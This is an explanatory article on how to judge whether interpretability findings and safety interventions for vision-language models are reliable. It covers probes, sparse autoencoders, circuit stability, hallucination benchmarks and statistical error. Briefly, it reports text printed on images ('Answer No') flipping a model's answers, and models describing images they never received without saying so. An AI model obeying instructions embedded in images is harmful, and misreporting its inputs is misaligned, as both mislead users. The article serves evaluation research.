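# How to judge whether interpretability findings and safety interventions for multimodal models are reliable

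## What counts as a reliable finding about a multimodal model?

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes more than one kind of input, such as text together with images or audio. Most research on how these models work internally concerns vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text. Interpretability researchers study what a model computes between input and output, such as which layer holds the information that a photograph contains a dog, or which internal change makes the model refuse a request. Some then use their findings to alter the model's internal numbers or the way it picks its next word, hoping it will describe fewer objects that aren't in the image or answer fewer dangerous requests. A finding can be wrong even when the model performs well, and an intervention can raise a score for reasons unrelated to its designers' explanation.

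### From picture to answer

A photograph shows a plate of broccoli and a cup on a table, but no fork. A user gives it to LLaVA-1.5 and asks, "Is there a fork on the table?" LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that researchers still used as a test bed in 2026, processes the image and question in three stages, described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023).

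Software first resizes the photograph to 336 × 336 pixels. A vision encoder, a network already trained to match images with captions, divides the photograph into squares 14 pixels wide and computes one vector (a list of numbers) for each. This produces a 24 × 24 grid of 576 vectors (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026). A projector, here a small two-layer network, then converts each vector to the length the language model uses. The converted vectors, called visual tokens, go into the input sequence alongside the vectors for the words of the question.

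The language decoder then processes the sequence much as it would text. At every layer and every position it computes a new vector, the activation, and a mechanism called attention lets each position use information from earlier ones. The last layer's activation at the last position yields a score, or logit, for every word in the vocabulary. The decoder converts these scores into probabilities and picks "No", or "Yes" if it gets the answer wrong. For a longer answer, it appends the chosen word and repeats these steps.

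Newer models keep this design but make changes that affect experiments. In Qwen3-VL, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the projector compresses each 2 × 2 block of encoder vectors into one visual token, and the model also adds visual information from three intermediate levels of the encoder to the activations of the first three decoder layers. Because image information enters the decoder at several depths, blanking the visual tokens only at the input does not remove all of it. Audio models typically use the same design with an audio encoder, which turns sound into a sequence of vectors that each cover a short stretch of time, so the tokens are ordered in time instead of arranged in a grid.

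### The tools and the claims they support

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a property. For the fork, they would collect activations $h$ from many photographs with and without forks and fit a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p(\text{fork}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe does well on photographs it was not fitted to, that supports a claim of the form "this is encoded here". It leaves open whether the model makes any use of the information when it answers, a limit that *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models*, a review of these methods, puts first among the weaknesses of probing.

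A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for encoded properties without a list of them in advance. It rewrites an activation $z$ as a sum of a few learned directions, called features:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e z + b_e), \qquad \hat z = W_d f + b_d, \qquad \text{loss} = \|z - \hat z\|^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat z$ resemble $z$, while the last term penalises using many features at once. A researcher or another model then inspects the inputs that strongly activate a feature and gives it a label such as "cutlery". The claim is again about encoding, but the label may be a guess made after the fact.

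Activation patching, also known as causal tracing, replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run and measures how the output changes. The experimenter needs two inputs, say the table with a fork and the same table without. Let $d$ be the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No". Copying one activation from the fork run into the no-fork run restores a share of the difference:

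$$\text{restored share} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{no fork}}}{d_{\text{fork}} - d_{\text{no fork}}}.$$

A value near 1 means this activation was enough to bring back the "Yes". Copying in the opposite direction, from the no-fork run into the fork run, tests whether the activation was needed for the "Yes". Patching supports the claim that an activation causes the output because the experimenter changes the activation and observes the result.

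A further kind of claim is that an intervention makes the model safer or more accurate. A steering direction is a vector $v$ that researchers add to an activation, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, or remove from it, $h' = h - (h \cdot v)v$ when $v$ has length 1. They often obtain $v$ by subtracting the average activation on one set of inputs from the average on another, such as requests the model answers and requests it refuses. A decoding change alters the word scores (logits) instead of the activations. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes contrastive decoding as running the model on both the original input and a modified one, then working with the difference in logits. For example, if "fork" scores just as high when the picture is unrecognisable, the subtraction lowers its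 score.

These claims differ in strength, and researchers sometimes conflate them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts them by computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which runs from association (what goes with what) through intervention (what happens if one changes something) to counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different). It finds that researchers repeatedly describe associational evidence in causal language. Even a successful intervention supports only a narrow claim. If fixing an activation at some value makes a model refuse, the experimenter has learned what would have caused refusal in that one pass through the network, and needs more evidence to make claims about refusal in general.

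### Four parts of reliability

Whatever the tool, a reliable result has four properties.

- Repeatability: the result returns when someone runs the same procedure again on the same data with a new random seed (the number that fixes a computer's random choices) or a new sample.
- Stability: the result holds when the input changes in ways that should not matter, such as a rewording of the question or a slightly brighter photograph.
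- Specificity: the effect disappears when the experimenter removes the content said to cause it and keeps everything else.
- Generality: the result holds on new data, models, tasks or modalities.

A detector can give consistent results without measuring what it is meant to measure. Suppose a team trains a detector to flag objects that a VLM makes up in its captions, using the activations at each object word. They test it on pairs of words, one naming a real object and one a made-up object, and it scores the made-up object higher in 85 of 100 pairs. Retraining with five new seeds gives 85 each time, and brightening the photographs a little barely changes the scores. Then a colleague keeps the captions word for word, swaps every photograph for an unrelated one, and runs the model over them again. Almost every object in the captions is now absent from the picture, so the scores should rise sharply.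 They don't change, which shows that the detector isn't measuring whether the objects are in the picture.

The detector had picked up each word's position in the caption. This VLM names the plainly visible things first and ends with guesses, so a word in position 60 gets a high score and a word in position 5 a low one, whatever the photograph contains. The detector is repeatable but has no specificity. It passes the brightness test because it ignores the photograph, which is why stability alone proves little. It also lacks generality, because it would miss most inventions on a model that writes captions of one short sentence. The example is realistic, since Chen and colleagues found that a word's position in the caption alone could compete with published detectors that read a model's internals.

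*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses different categories. It counts consistency across random seeds, small changes in settings and paraphrases all as stability, and it proposes a score for consistency across seeds. To compute the score, researchers apply the method several times with different seeds, measure how similar the two sets of features or mechanisms are for each pair of runs, and average the results. Five runs give ten pairs, and the score reaches its maximum if every run finds the same set.

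Changes of seed should be tested separately from changes of input because a failure across seeds points to the analyst's procedure, while a failure under paraphrase may come from the procedure or the model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls for falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and concludes that none of four common families of methods currently meets all three. Falsifiability is close to specificity here, since both require that some possible result would count against the explanation. In the invented case, swapping the photographs produced such a result, which rerunning the same analysis could not have done.

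### What images add to the difficulty

A ten-word question has about ten token positions to examine, but an image has hundreds. *Don't Ask the LLM* reports up to 2,880 when software splits a large image into tiles and encodes each one separately. Neighbouring patches carry overlapping information, so replacing a single activation may change nothing, while replacing all of them amounts to swapping the image. Patches also don't follow the outlines of objects. A fork may span thirty patches that each include some of the tablecloth, so no single visual token corresponds to "fork" the way a text token does.

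Any test of specificity requires removing content on purpose, which is harder in images than in text. In a text, one can replace a word with a similar one. For images, *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* lists random noise and pairs of images that differ in one concept, such as a cat in place of a dog. Other experimenters use a blank image, but a black rectangle is still a picture, and a model may describe it as one. An array of zeros is black if it goes in before the software rescales the pixel values, and a flat average colour if it goes in afterwards. Deleting the visual tokens shifts the position of every word that follows. The choice of replacement also affects what the experiment tests. Replacing a fork with a spoon tests whether a layer carries the difference between them, while covering the same region with noise tests whether anything there matters. Two studies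 that use different replacements can therefore disagree without either having made a mistake.

A model can also reach the same answer in two ways. It can say "fork" because the picture shows one, or because forks usually accompany plates in the text it learned from, which is called the language prior. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives an example very like the table above, in which a captioning model added a fork to a plate of broccoli. A model that predicted objects from the image alone did not list a fork, but a model that predicted the next word from the preceding words ranked "fork" first.

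Recent multimodal models can answer many benchmark questions without seeing the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of 2025 the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images, and the models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with them. That figure is not corrected for guessing, which alone would score 25% on a test with four options, nearly a third of an accuracy of 80%. Guessing does not explain another result from the same study. The team trained a text-only model of 3 billion parameters (small by current standards) on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat both the leading multimodal models and radiologists on the held-out questions. So the wording of those questions gives away many of the answers. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that, for 46.1% of its questions, at least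 one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image, though this count is generous because one good guess among the five is enough. It also found that the image's contribution varied widely by subject, from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points of accuracy across ten domains.

None of this proves that a model ignores an image when it has one, since it may use the image even if it could have guessed the answer without it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's responses with and without the image to label those that do not depend on it. It treats the label as a behavioural proxy, because the output alone cannot show whether the model used the image. Internal evidence could be most useful where outputs cannot settle this question, but a mistaken internal explanation would also be hardest to notice there.

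The last difficulty is that the same image can reach a model in different forms, or not reach it at all. An 896 × 896 pixel image becomes 1,024 visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in Qwen3-VL, by the formulas in *VTCBench* (2025). Google's Gemma 3 computes 4,096 patch vectors for an image of that size and averages them down to 256, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). In Qwen models since Qwen2-VL, the number of tokens also changes in small steps with image size, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026). Two laboratories that saved the same photograph at different sizes would therefore give the same Qwen model different token sequences, and a finding about "visual token 310" would refer to different parts of the scene. Asadi and colleagues note that when an image fails to upload, models do not flag the failure and instead describe an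 image they never received.

### The case against explaining one modality at a time

*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) argues that researchers should stop using explanations that treat each modality separately, because they systematically misrepresent models that combine modalities. Its main example is a clinical model that reads a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes and reports pneumonia. A standard method applied to the image produces a heatmap over the lungs, and another applied to the text highlights words about symptoms. A model that relied on a phrase in the notes and ignored the X-ray could produce the same two maps. The maps can therefore wrongly suggest that the model weighed both inputs, and a clinician would have no way to tell. Agarwal argues that attention weights do not solve this problem, because they show where information flows but not whether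 it determined the outcome.

Agarwal proposes three principles for explanations that would do better. Write $f(\mathbf{x})$ for the model's output on the full input and $f(\mathbf{x}_{-m})$ for its output when a neutral reference, such as a blank image or an empty text, replaces modality $m$. What he calls Granger modality influence compares two changes, the change in the output and the change in the explanation $\mathcal{E}_m$ for that modality:

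$$\Delta f_m = |f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}_{-m})|, \qquad \Delta E_m \geq \alpha_m \Delta f_m - \beta_m,$$

with constants $\alpha_m > 0$ and $\beta_m \geq 0$. If taking away the X-ray overturns the diagnosis, the explanation for the X-ray must change substantially as well.

Under synergistic faithfulness, a model's output should stay close to the original if we keep only the parts of a modality that the explanation marks as important, and change markedly if we remove only those parts. Unified stability limits how much an explanation may change when the input changes in ways that should not matter. This covers both changes to the modality being explained, such as a synonym or an imperceptible change to the image, and slight changes to another modality. In a violation that Agarwal shows, a tiny change to a photograph of a dog beside a bicycle left the model's caption the same, but the explanation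 now ranked the concept "memes" above "puppy" and "labrador".

The principles correspond roughly to specificity and stability, and they describe well what to look for, but Agarwal's formulas do less than he intends. The inequality for modality influence sets only a lower bound. If the model ignores the X-ray, $\Delta f_m$ is zero and any explanation satisfies the condition, including the misleading heatmap over the lungs. Agarwal writes that the explanation should not change in that case either, but requiring this would take an upper bound as well. The "keep" test has a similar problem when the notes alone decide the answer, because the output stays the same whichever part of the X-ray one keeps, so every heatmap passes. The "remove" test catches that case, but it fails when the picture and the text are each sufficient, because removing either one changes nothing. All of this also depends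 on the neutral reference, and nobody has one for images.

Agarwal illustrates his position with examples but does not measure how often separate explanations mislead. He thinks the assumptions behind activation patching and SAEs, two methods from text-only models, do not yet hold for multimodal architectures. Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* that such methods extend to multimodal models with moderate adjustments, particularly when researchers treat visual and textual inputs alike. The two views conflict less than they seem to. Patching between two photographs while the question stays fixed already tests how the image affects the answer to a text question, so Agarwal's objection does not apply to it. His objection does apply to presenting two heatmaps side by side as an explanation of how a model combined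 its inputs.

### How researchers score the results

Hallucination is output that the input does not support. Most tests look for the simplest form, in which the model reports an object that is not in the image. Two of these tests recur throughout the literature.

Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?", in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. Half the questions concern objects that are present and half concern objects that are absent. The testers pick the absent objects at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from those that most often appear alongside the objects in the image. A language prior should cause the most errors in this last, "adversarial" version. Accuracy should be read together with the share of "yes" answers. On the random version, the original LLaVA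 said "yes" to 95% of the questions and was right on 54%, barely better than the 50% a model would score by always saying "yes".

CHAIR, from Rohrbach and colleagues, scores free captions. A program finds the object words in a caption, maps synonyms onto a list of 80 object types, and checks them against human annotations of the image:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

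A caption that mentions a woman, a phone and a bench, when there is no bench, has a $\text{CHAIR}_i$ of one third. CHAIR scores can also change with the wording of the prompt. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", $\text{CHAIR}_s$ rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. The descriptions were longer, which gave the model more chances to make errors. An intervention that only shortens captions can therefore appear to reduce hallucination.

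Safety studies rely on two rates. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers in a way judged harmful, and the benign refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Either rate means little alone, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero but also refuses every harmless request. Both rates depend on the judge, which is the person or, more often, the model that labels each output.

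The usual metric for detectors and probes is AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Chance is 0.5, or 50 when reported as a percentage. The detector in the invented example had an AUROC of 0.85, but readers couldn't tell from that number what it was detecting.

Any of these figures comes from a limited sample, and a confidence interval expresses how much that matters. A 95% interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. For a share $p$ measured on $n$ independent cases it is roughly

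$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}.$$

If 20 of 100 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 12% to 28%. With 200 successes in 1,000 attacks, it narrows to between 17.5% and 22.5%. A drop from 20% to 15% on 100 prompts is therefore well within the variation expected from choosing different prompts. The interval accounts only for this variation. Random choices in training the probe or sampling the model's answers add more uncertainty, as do the judge's mistakes.

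## How much does a result change when the experiment is repeated?

When someone repeats an experiment on a multimodal model, the result can change for five reasons, which need separating.

- Sampled outputs: a model usually picks each word at random according to its probability, so the same request can produce a different answer.
- The data drawn: another 300 photographs from the same collection would include easier or harder cases.
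- Prompt wording: "Is there a fork?" and "Can you see a fork?" ask the same thing, but a model may answer them differently.
- The training seed of the analysis tool: probes and SAEs usually start from random weights, and two starts can lead to different results.
- The analyst's settings: someone has to choose a threshold, a way to corrupt the input and a way to average over examples, and a colleague might choose differently.

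A random seed can fix the words a model samples, the data selected or the starting weights. A reader therefore learns little from "mean over three seeds" unless the authors state which of these the seed controlled.

### Items and runs in one standard error

Suppose a team asks a VLM $n$ questions and runs the whole experiment $R$ times. Let $y_{ir}$ be 1 if the answer to question $i$ in run $r$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and split it up as

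$$y_{ir} = \mu + a_i + s_r + e_{ir}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the true average, $a_i$ is how much easier or harder question $i$ is than average, and $s_r$ is a shift that affects every question in run $r$, as a badly trained probe would. The remainder $e_{ir}$ includes the luck of sampling one particular answer. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, then follows from the variances of these parts:

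$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nR}.$$

If a team trains only one probe, testing it on 10,000 questions doesn't reduce the uncertainty from variation between training runs. Nor does repeating the experiment 100 times on the same 43 videos reduce the uncertainty from the choice of videos. A "±" reported over a few seeds is usually the standard deviation across runs, which leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of items.

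Treating repeated runs as new data makes a result look more precise than it is. Take a table of 900 rows made up of 300 templates (fixed pairs of an image and a question), each answered under three sampling seeds. Answers to the same template tend to agree, say with a correlation $\rho$ of 0.8, and no run shifts all the answers at once. With $m$ rows per template, the number of independent rows that would carry the same information is

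$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{900}{1 + 2 \times 0.8} \approx 346.$$

At an accuracy of 70%, the 95% interval is ±4.8 percentage points, whereas treating all 900 rows as independent gives ±3.0. More seeds would hardly narrow the interval, because one seed is equivalent to 300 independent rows, three are equivalent to 346, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 375. Adding a hundred new templates under a single seed would narrow it more than adding seeds.

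The team can calculate the standard error without knowing $\rho$ by averaging the three answers to each template and using the 300 averages. The same approach works when several rows share a photograph, as they do in POPE, or when they are paraphrases of one question. It isn't needed when every row is new. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) also reports 900 instances under three seeds for its main model, but each seed generates 300 new charts, so the 900 rows can count as separate observations.

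Comparing a model with and without an intervention requires another adjustment, because both versions answer the same questions. Suppose the intervention raises accuracy on 300 questions from 70% to 74% by correcting 24 wrong answers and making 12 right answers wrong. If the team treats the two scores as independent, the gain is 4 points ± 7.2. If it computes the difference on each question and takes the standard error of those differences, the gain is 4 points ± 3.9. The margin is smaller because each question's difficulty affects both versions and largely cancels out when one result is subtracted from the other.

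### The same request, a different answer

In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a hosted model's results vary when identical requests are repeated. They used 43 home videos of preschool children at play, 12 rated by experts as showing autism and 31 as showing typical development. They sent the same requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro five times at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model always choose the most likely word. Accuracy averaged 73.0% with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and the best and worst runs differed by 7.0 points, or three videos.

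The team then ran eight configurations of its screening system on the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with three decoding seeds, and counted the videos whose label changed between runs. This flip rate ranged from 16.3% to 37.2% (7 to 16 of the 43 videos), with a median of 19.8%. Li and colleagues offer two explanations. Reasoning models sample a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the provider's servers process requests in batches, which can change the arithmetic slightly between runs. The server explanation comes from earlier work, and the team did not test it. Users of a hosted model can't correct either cause, but researchers who run an open model on their own machines have much more control.

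The ±3.5 covers only the spread between runs. With 43 videos and an accuracy of 73%, the choice of videos alone gives a standard error of 6.8 points, or a 95% interval of about ±13 points. The full system, in which the model lists the behaviours it observes and a fixed formula turns the list into a score, shows a similar gap. Its AUROC was 0.851 ± 0.012 over three runs, but the interval that accounts for the choice of videos is 0.72 to 1.00.

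Accuracy can also stay the same across runs while the answers to individual examples change. The full system labelled 37 of the 43 videos correctly in each of the three runs, so its accuracy was 86.0% ± 0.0. But which videos it got right varied, and only 32 were labelled correctly in all three runs. An interpretability study that ran the model once to select "examples the model gets right", then looked for the cause, would be selecting partly on luck.

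### Small shifts and rephrasings

Even with sampling switched off, answers can depend on details that shouldn't matter. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked models the same questions about slightly altered images. They shifted the picture sideways by up to 16 pixels, wrapping the pixels pushed off one edge around to the other. They also cropped or padded the edges, shrank the image by a tenth, rotated it by 30 degrees and printed short phrases on it. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" when asked whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies, and "no" after they shifted the picture two pixels left. The probability of "yes" changed by a large amount, so the different answer was not just the result of a small change near the threshold between "yes" and "no".

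On NaturalBench, a set of questions about natural photographs, a single sideways shift changed this model's answer in 6% of cases. Across all eight shifts, the answer changed at least once for 17% of images. If each shift had an independent 6% chance of changing the answer, about 39% of images would be affected, so the instability is concentrated in certain images. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were no more stable on a smaller sample, with 19% and 17% of images affected. These models are old, and current ones may do better.

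The study's shift and resizing results are better evidence of instability than its headline totals. At least one of the 27 alterations changed GPT-4o's answer on 93% of images, but almost entirely because of the printed phrases, which included instructions such as "Answer No". A rotation can also change the correct answer to a question about direction. Shrinking the image changed 8% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers and 2% of LLaVA-1.5's. A likely reason is that LLaVA-1.5 resizes every image to the same dimensions anyway, while Qwen models do not.

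When Rosenfeld and colleagues had a language model reword the questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept the same answer across all versions of a little over 60% of items, about the same share as when the images were changed. Its answers stayed the same under both kinds of change for only about half the items. Attaching an image to a text request can also change whether a model refuses it, so safety scores can depend on whether the test requests include images.

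These rates give a baseline for judging interventions. If editing an activation changes 6% of the answers, the edit has had no more effect than moving the photograph a few pixels. When researchers patch activations between two photographs, part of the measured effect may similarly come from how the objects happened to line up with the grid of image patches. Repeating the measurement on shifted copies of the photographs would show how much.

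### Circuits that change with the data and the settings

A circuit is a small part of a model that researchers think performs a particular task. To find one, they treat the model as a graph in which each attention head and feed-forward layer is a node, and each edge carries one node's output to a later node. Even a small model has tens of thousands of edges, so patching them one at a time is slow. Edge attribution patching instead estimates every edge's effect at the same time.

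1. The researcher prepares pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The book on the table" and "The books on the table", and records the activation $a_e$ on every edge $e$ for both.
2. A backward pass through the model gives the gradient of an output score $M$, here the probability of singular verbs minus that of plural ones. The gradient shows how much $M$ would change if the activation on each edge changed slightly.
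3. The estimated effect of replacing the activation for prompt $x$ with the one for prompt $x'$ is the product $$S(e) \approx \big(a_e(x') - a_e(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_e}.$$
4. The researcher averages these scores over many pairs, keeps the edges with the largest absolute values and removes any that no longer connect to the rest.

A common refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. In both versions, a small change in an edge's score can add it to the circuit or remove it, because the final selection keeps only edges that score above a cut-off.

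Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how often this procedure returns the same circuit. They used three standard tasks: matching a verb to its noun, naming the right person in a short story, and completing a year with a later one. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, all of which are text-only models. For two circuits with edge sets $A$ and $B$, they computed the Jaccard index,

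$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edge in common. Two circuits of 20 edges that share 10 have an index of 10/30, or 0.33.

To imitate drawing new data, Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement (the bootstrap) and searched for a circuit each time. The mean overlap between circuits was 0.561. At that overlap, two circuits of 20 edges would share about 14. Overlap was higher for newly generated prompts (0.790) and paraphrases (0.799), even though resampling only reuses old prompts. One reason may be that a resample repeats some prompts and omits others, so it behaves like a smaller dataset. The averages also cover different tasks, because the team did not paraphrase the verb prompts.

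Part of this variation exists before anyone selects a circuit. In GPT-2 small, the team also measured each edge's effect exactly, without the gradient approximation. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With the approximation, it often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise to effects that already differ between prompts.

Changing the settings while keeping the data fixed had much larger effects in some cases. The team ran seven configurations on the instruction-tuned Llama model and compared the resulting circuits with the "median" circuit, the one most typical of the seven. In the year task, a configuration that averaged the scores differently and used another kind of replacement activation produced a circuit with an overlap of 0.086 with the median. The two circuits had 10 and 28 edges and shared three. Because of this size difference, the overlap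 could not have exceeded 0.36, so 0.086 slightly exaggerates how much they differ. In the task about people, another configuration had an overlap of 0.071, or one shared edge between circuits of nine and six edges.

Low overlap between circuits should be interpreted differently in the two tasks. Méloux and colleagues also report how often a circuit on its own gives a different output from the full model. In the year task, both circuits did so on about 20% of inputs. Two almost separate sets of edges therefore imitated the model equally well, which leaves no reason to single out either as the mechanism. In the task about people, both circuits differed from the model on 69% of inputs, so the low overlap there is between two poor explanations.

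The strength of the corruption also matters. Some experimenters create the second prompt by adding random noise to the first, and in GPT-2 small, increasing the noise changed which edges were selected. Causal tracing on images often uses noise too, so its results depend on the random seed. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, and their own average overlap is well below that threshold.

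*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of variance. Resampling variance is how much a circuit changes when researchers draw new prompts from the same source, and rephrasing variance is how much it changes when they reword the prompts. Sample-wise variance is how much a fixed circuit's accuracy in imitating the model differs between prompts. A circuit that imitates the model well on average can still score very badly on some prompts. The study covers only text models, from the GPT-2 and Pythia families.

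They reduce resampling variance with a better estimate of each edge's effect. EAP-IG moves from one prompt to the other in $K$ equal steps and gives the gradient at every step the same weight. The new method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the activation moved during that step:

$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}, \qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big).$$

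Across four separate samples of 1,000 prompts per task, the circuits CEAP found overlapped at least as much as those EAP-IG found. Some of the instability in earlier results therefore came from the method used to find the circuits.

The variance across rephrased prompts appears to come from the models themselves. Wu and colleagues computed a circuit for each prompt in the verb task on GPT-2 small and found two groups of sentence templates. Circuits within a group had a lot in common but shared almost nothing with circuits from the other group. A circuit averaged over both groups may describe neither. This could also explain why paraphrasing seemed to have fairly little effect in the earlier study, which averaged over many prompts before selecting edges.

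Wu and colleagues consider sample-wise variance largely benign, because it comes mostly from how researchers score a circuit. Let $Q_{\text{full}}$ be the change in the output score when the whole model goes from one prompt to the other, and $Q_{\text{circuit}}$ the change when only the circuit responds. The score for a bad fit is

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{full}}}\right|.$$

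If the full change is 0.50 and the circuit gives 0.45, $U$ is 0.1. If the full change is 0.01 and the circuit gives 0.06, the error is still 0.05 but $U$ is 5. The worst scores therefore tend to occur on prompts where the model's behaviour barely changes, which is a good reason not to discard a circuit over a few extreme values. Edges that change when someone redraws the data or rewords the prompts still count against a circuit.

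Neither study shows how stable circuits are in VLMs. Similar instability is likely because the circuits are selected in the same way, and images can vary in more ways than sentence templates. But we can't assume that the overlap figures would be the same.

### Features that recur and features that don't

Two SAEs that learn from the same activations number their features arbitrarily, so feature 310 in one has no particular relation to feature 310 in the other. To compare them, researchers represent each feature by its decoder vector $d_i$, the direction it adds to the reconstructed activation, and look for the closest direction in the other SAE:

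$$\text{match}(i) = \max_j \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d'_j\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A common rule is to count a feature as found again if the similarity is at least 0.7. Random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions have a similarity near 0, so 0.7 is far above chance, but two directions can meet this threshold and still be about 45 degrees apart.

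Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, again a text-only model. They used the same data in the same order for all 96, so only the random starting weights differed. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while 9.8% reappeared in 5% or fewer. Longer training reduced the unstable group but didn't remove it, and about 8% remained after 10 billion tokens.

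The unstable features mattered less to the model. Removing four times as many of them as stable features still did less damage to the reconstruction. They also responded more often to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. A plausible label is no substitute for checking whether a feature is stable, because SAEs trained on a network with random weights can also produce features with plausible labels.

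Gerasimov and colleagues found that although the individual directions of unstable features differed between seeds, together they spanned much the same subspace (a region of activation space), just as two sets of axes that point different ways can describe positions on the same tabletop. The team tested this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where it knew the true features. SAEs almost always recovered the 80 features that pointed in general directions, but they recovered each of the 20 that lay in a single plane in only about a quarter of runs.

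In GPT-2, the shared subspace has about 60% as many effective dimensions as the whole space by the team's measure, and a random subspace of that size would already capture about 60% of the squared length of an average direction. The main directions from one seed described another seed's unstable features nearly as well as that seed's own main directions did, which is better evidence that the subspace is shared. The artificial data show that a shared subspace can produce unstable features, but not that it explains all of them.

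The number of features that count as shared also depends on the matching rule and on how the autoencoder is trained. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) used a stricter rule on the small text model Pythia-70M, counting a feature as shared only if it had a one-to-one match on which the encoder and decoder agreed. Under 2% of features passed across three seeds. Adding a penalty on large weights raised the share to about 35% of the features still in use, but it also switched off around 90% of the dictionary. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the gain comes from having fewer features.

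By comparison, the agreement reported for a VLM looks remarkably high. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) retrained their SAEs for eight layers of PaliGemma 2, changing only the seed and the order of the data. Features with the same index in the original and retrained SAEs had a mean cosine similarity of 0.93, and 84% of features scored at least 0.9. For more than 99.5% of features, the best match had the same index. The ten features the study relies on most had a mean of 0.98.

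The two runs almost certainly shared an initialisation. Batra and colleagues state that they started each SAE in this comparison of models from an existing one, in this case a Gemma Scope SAE that others had trained on the text-only Gemma 2. They don't repeat this where they describe the second seed, but they say they varied only the seed and the data order. The feature numbering is the strongest evidence, because with independent random starts, a feature would have about one chance in 16,384 of finding its best match at the same number in the other run.

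The 0.93 therefore measures how much two further training runs drift apart from a common start. Most features had changed little, since three quarters still had a cosine of about 0.88 or more with their text-only starting point. This is a sensible check for Batra and colleagues' purpose of tracking how a known feature changes when a language model learns to handle images. It doesn't contradict the instability found in GPT-2, because only the GPT-2 seeds controlled the starting weights. A comparable test would train two text SAEs from separate random starts, adapt both to PaliGemma 2 and match the resulting features by cosine.

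Another experiment in the same study suggests that an SAE's starting weights matter a great deal. On the VLM LLaVA-MORE, removing spatial features from the adapted SAE lowered accuracy on questions about spatial relations by 10.1 points on average. The team also trained an SAE from random weights on the same data, and removing the ten features they selected as spatial had no such effect. But they had to select those features by a different method, since there was no earlier SAE to compare them with, so the difference could come from the starting weights, the selection method, or both.

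### Answers that are consistent and wrong

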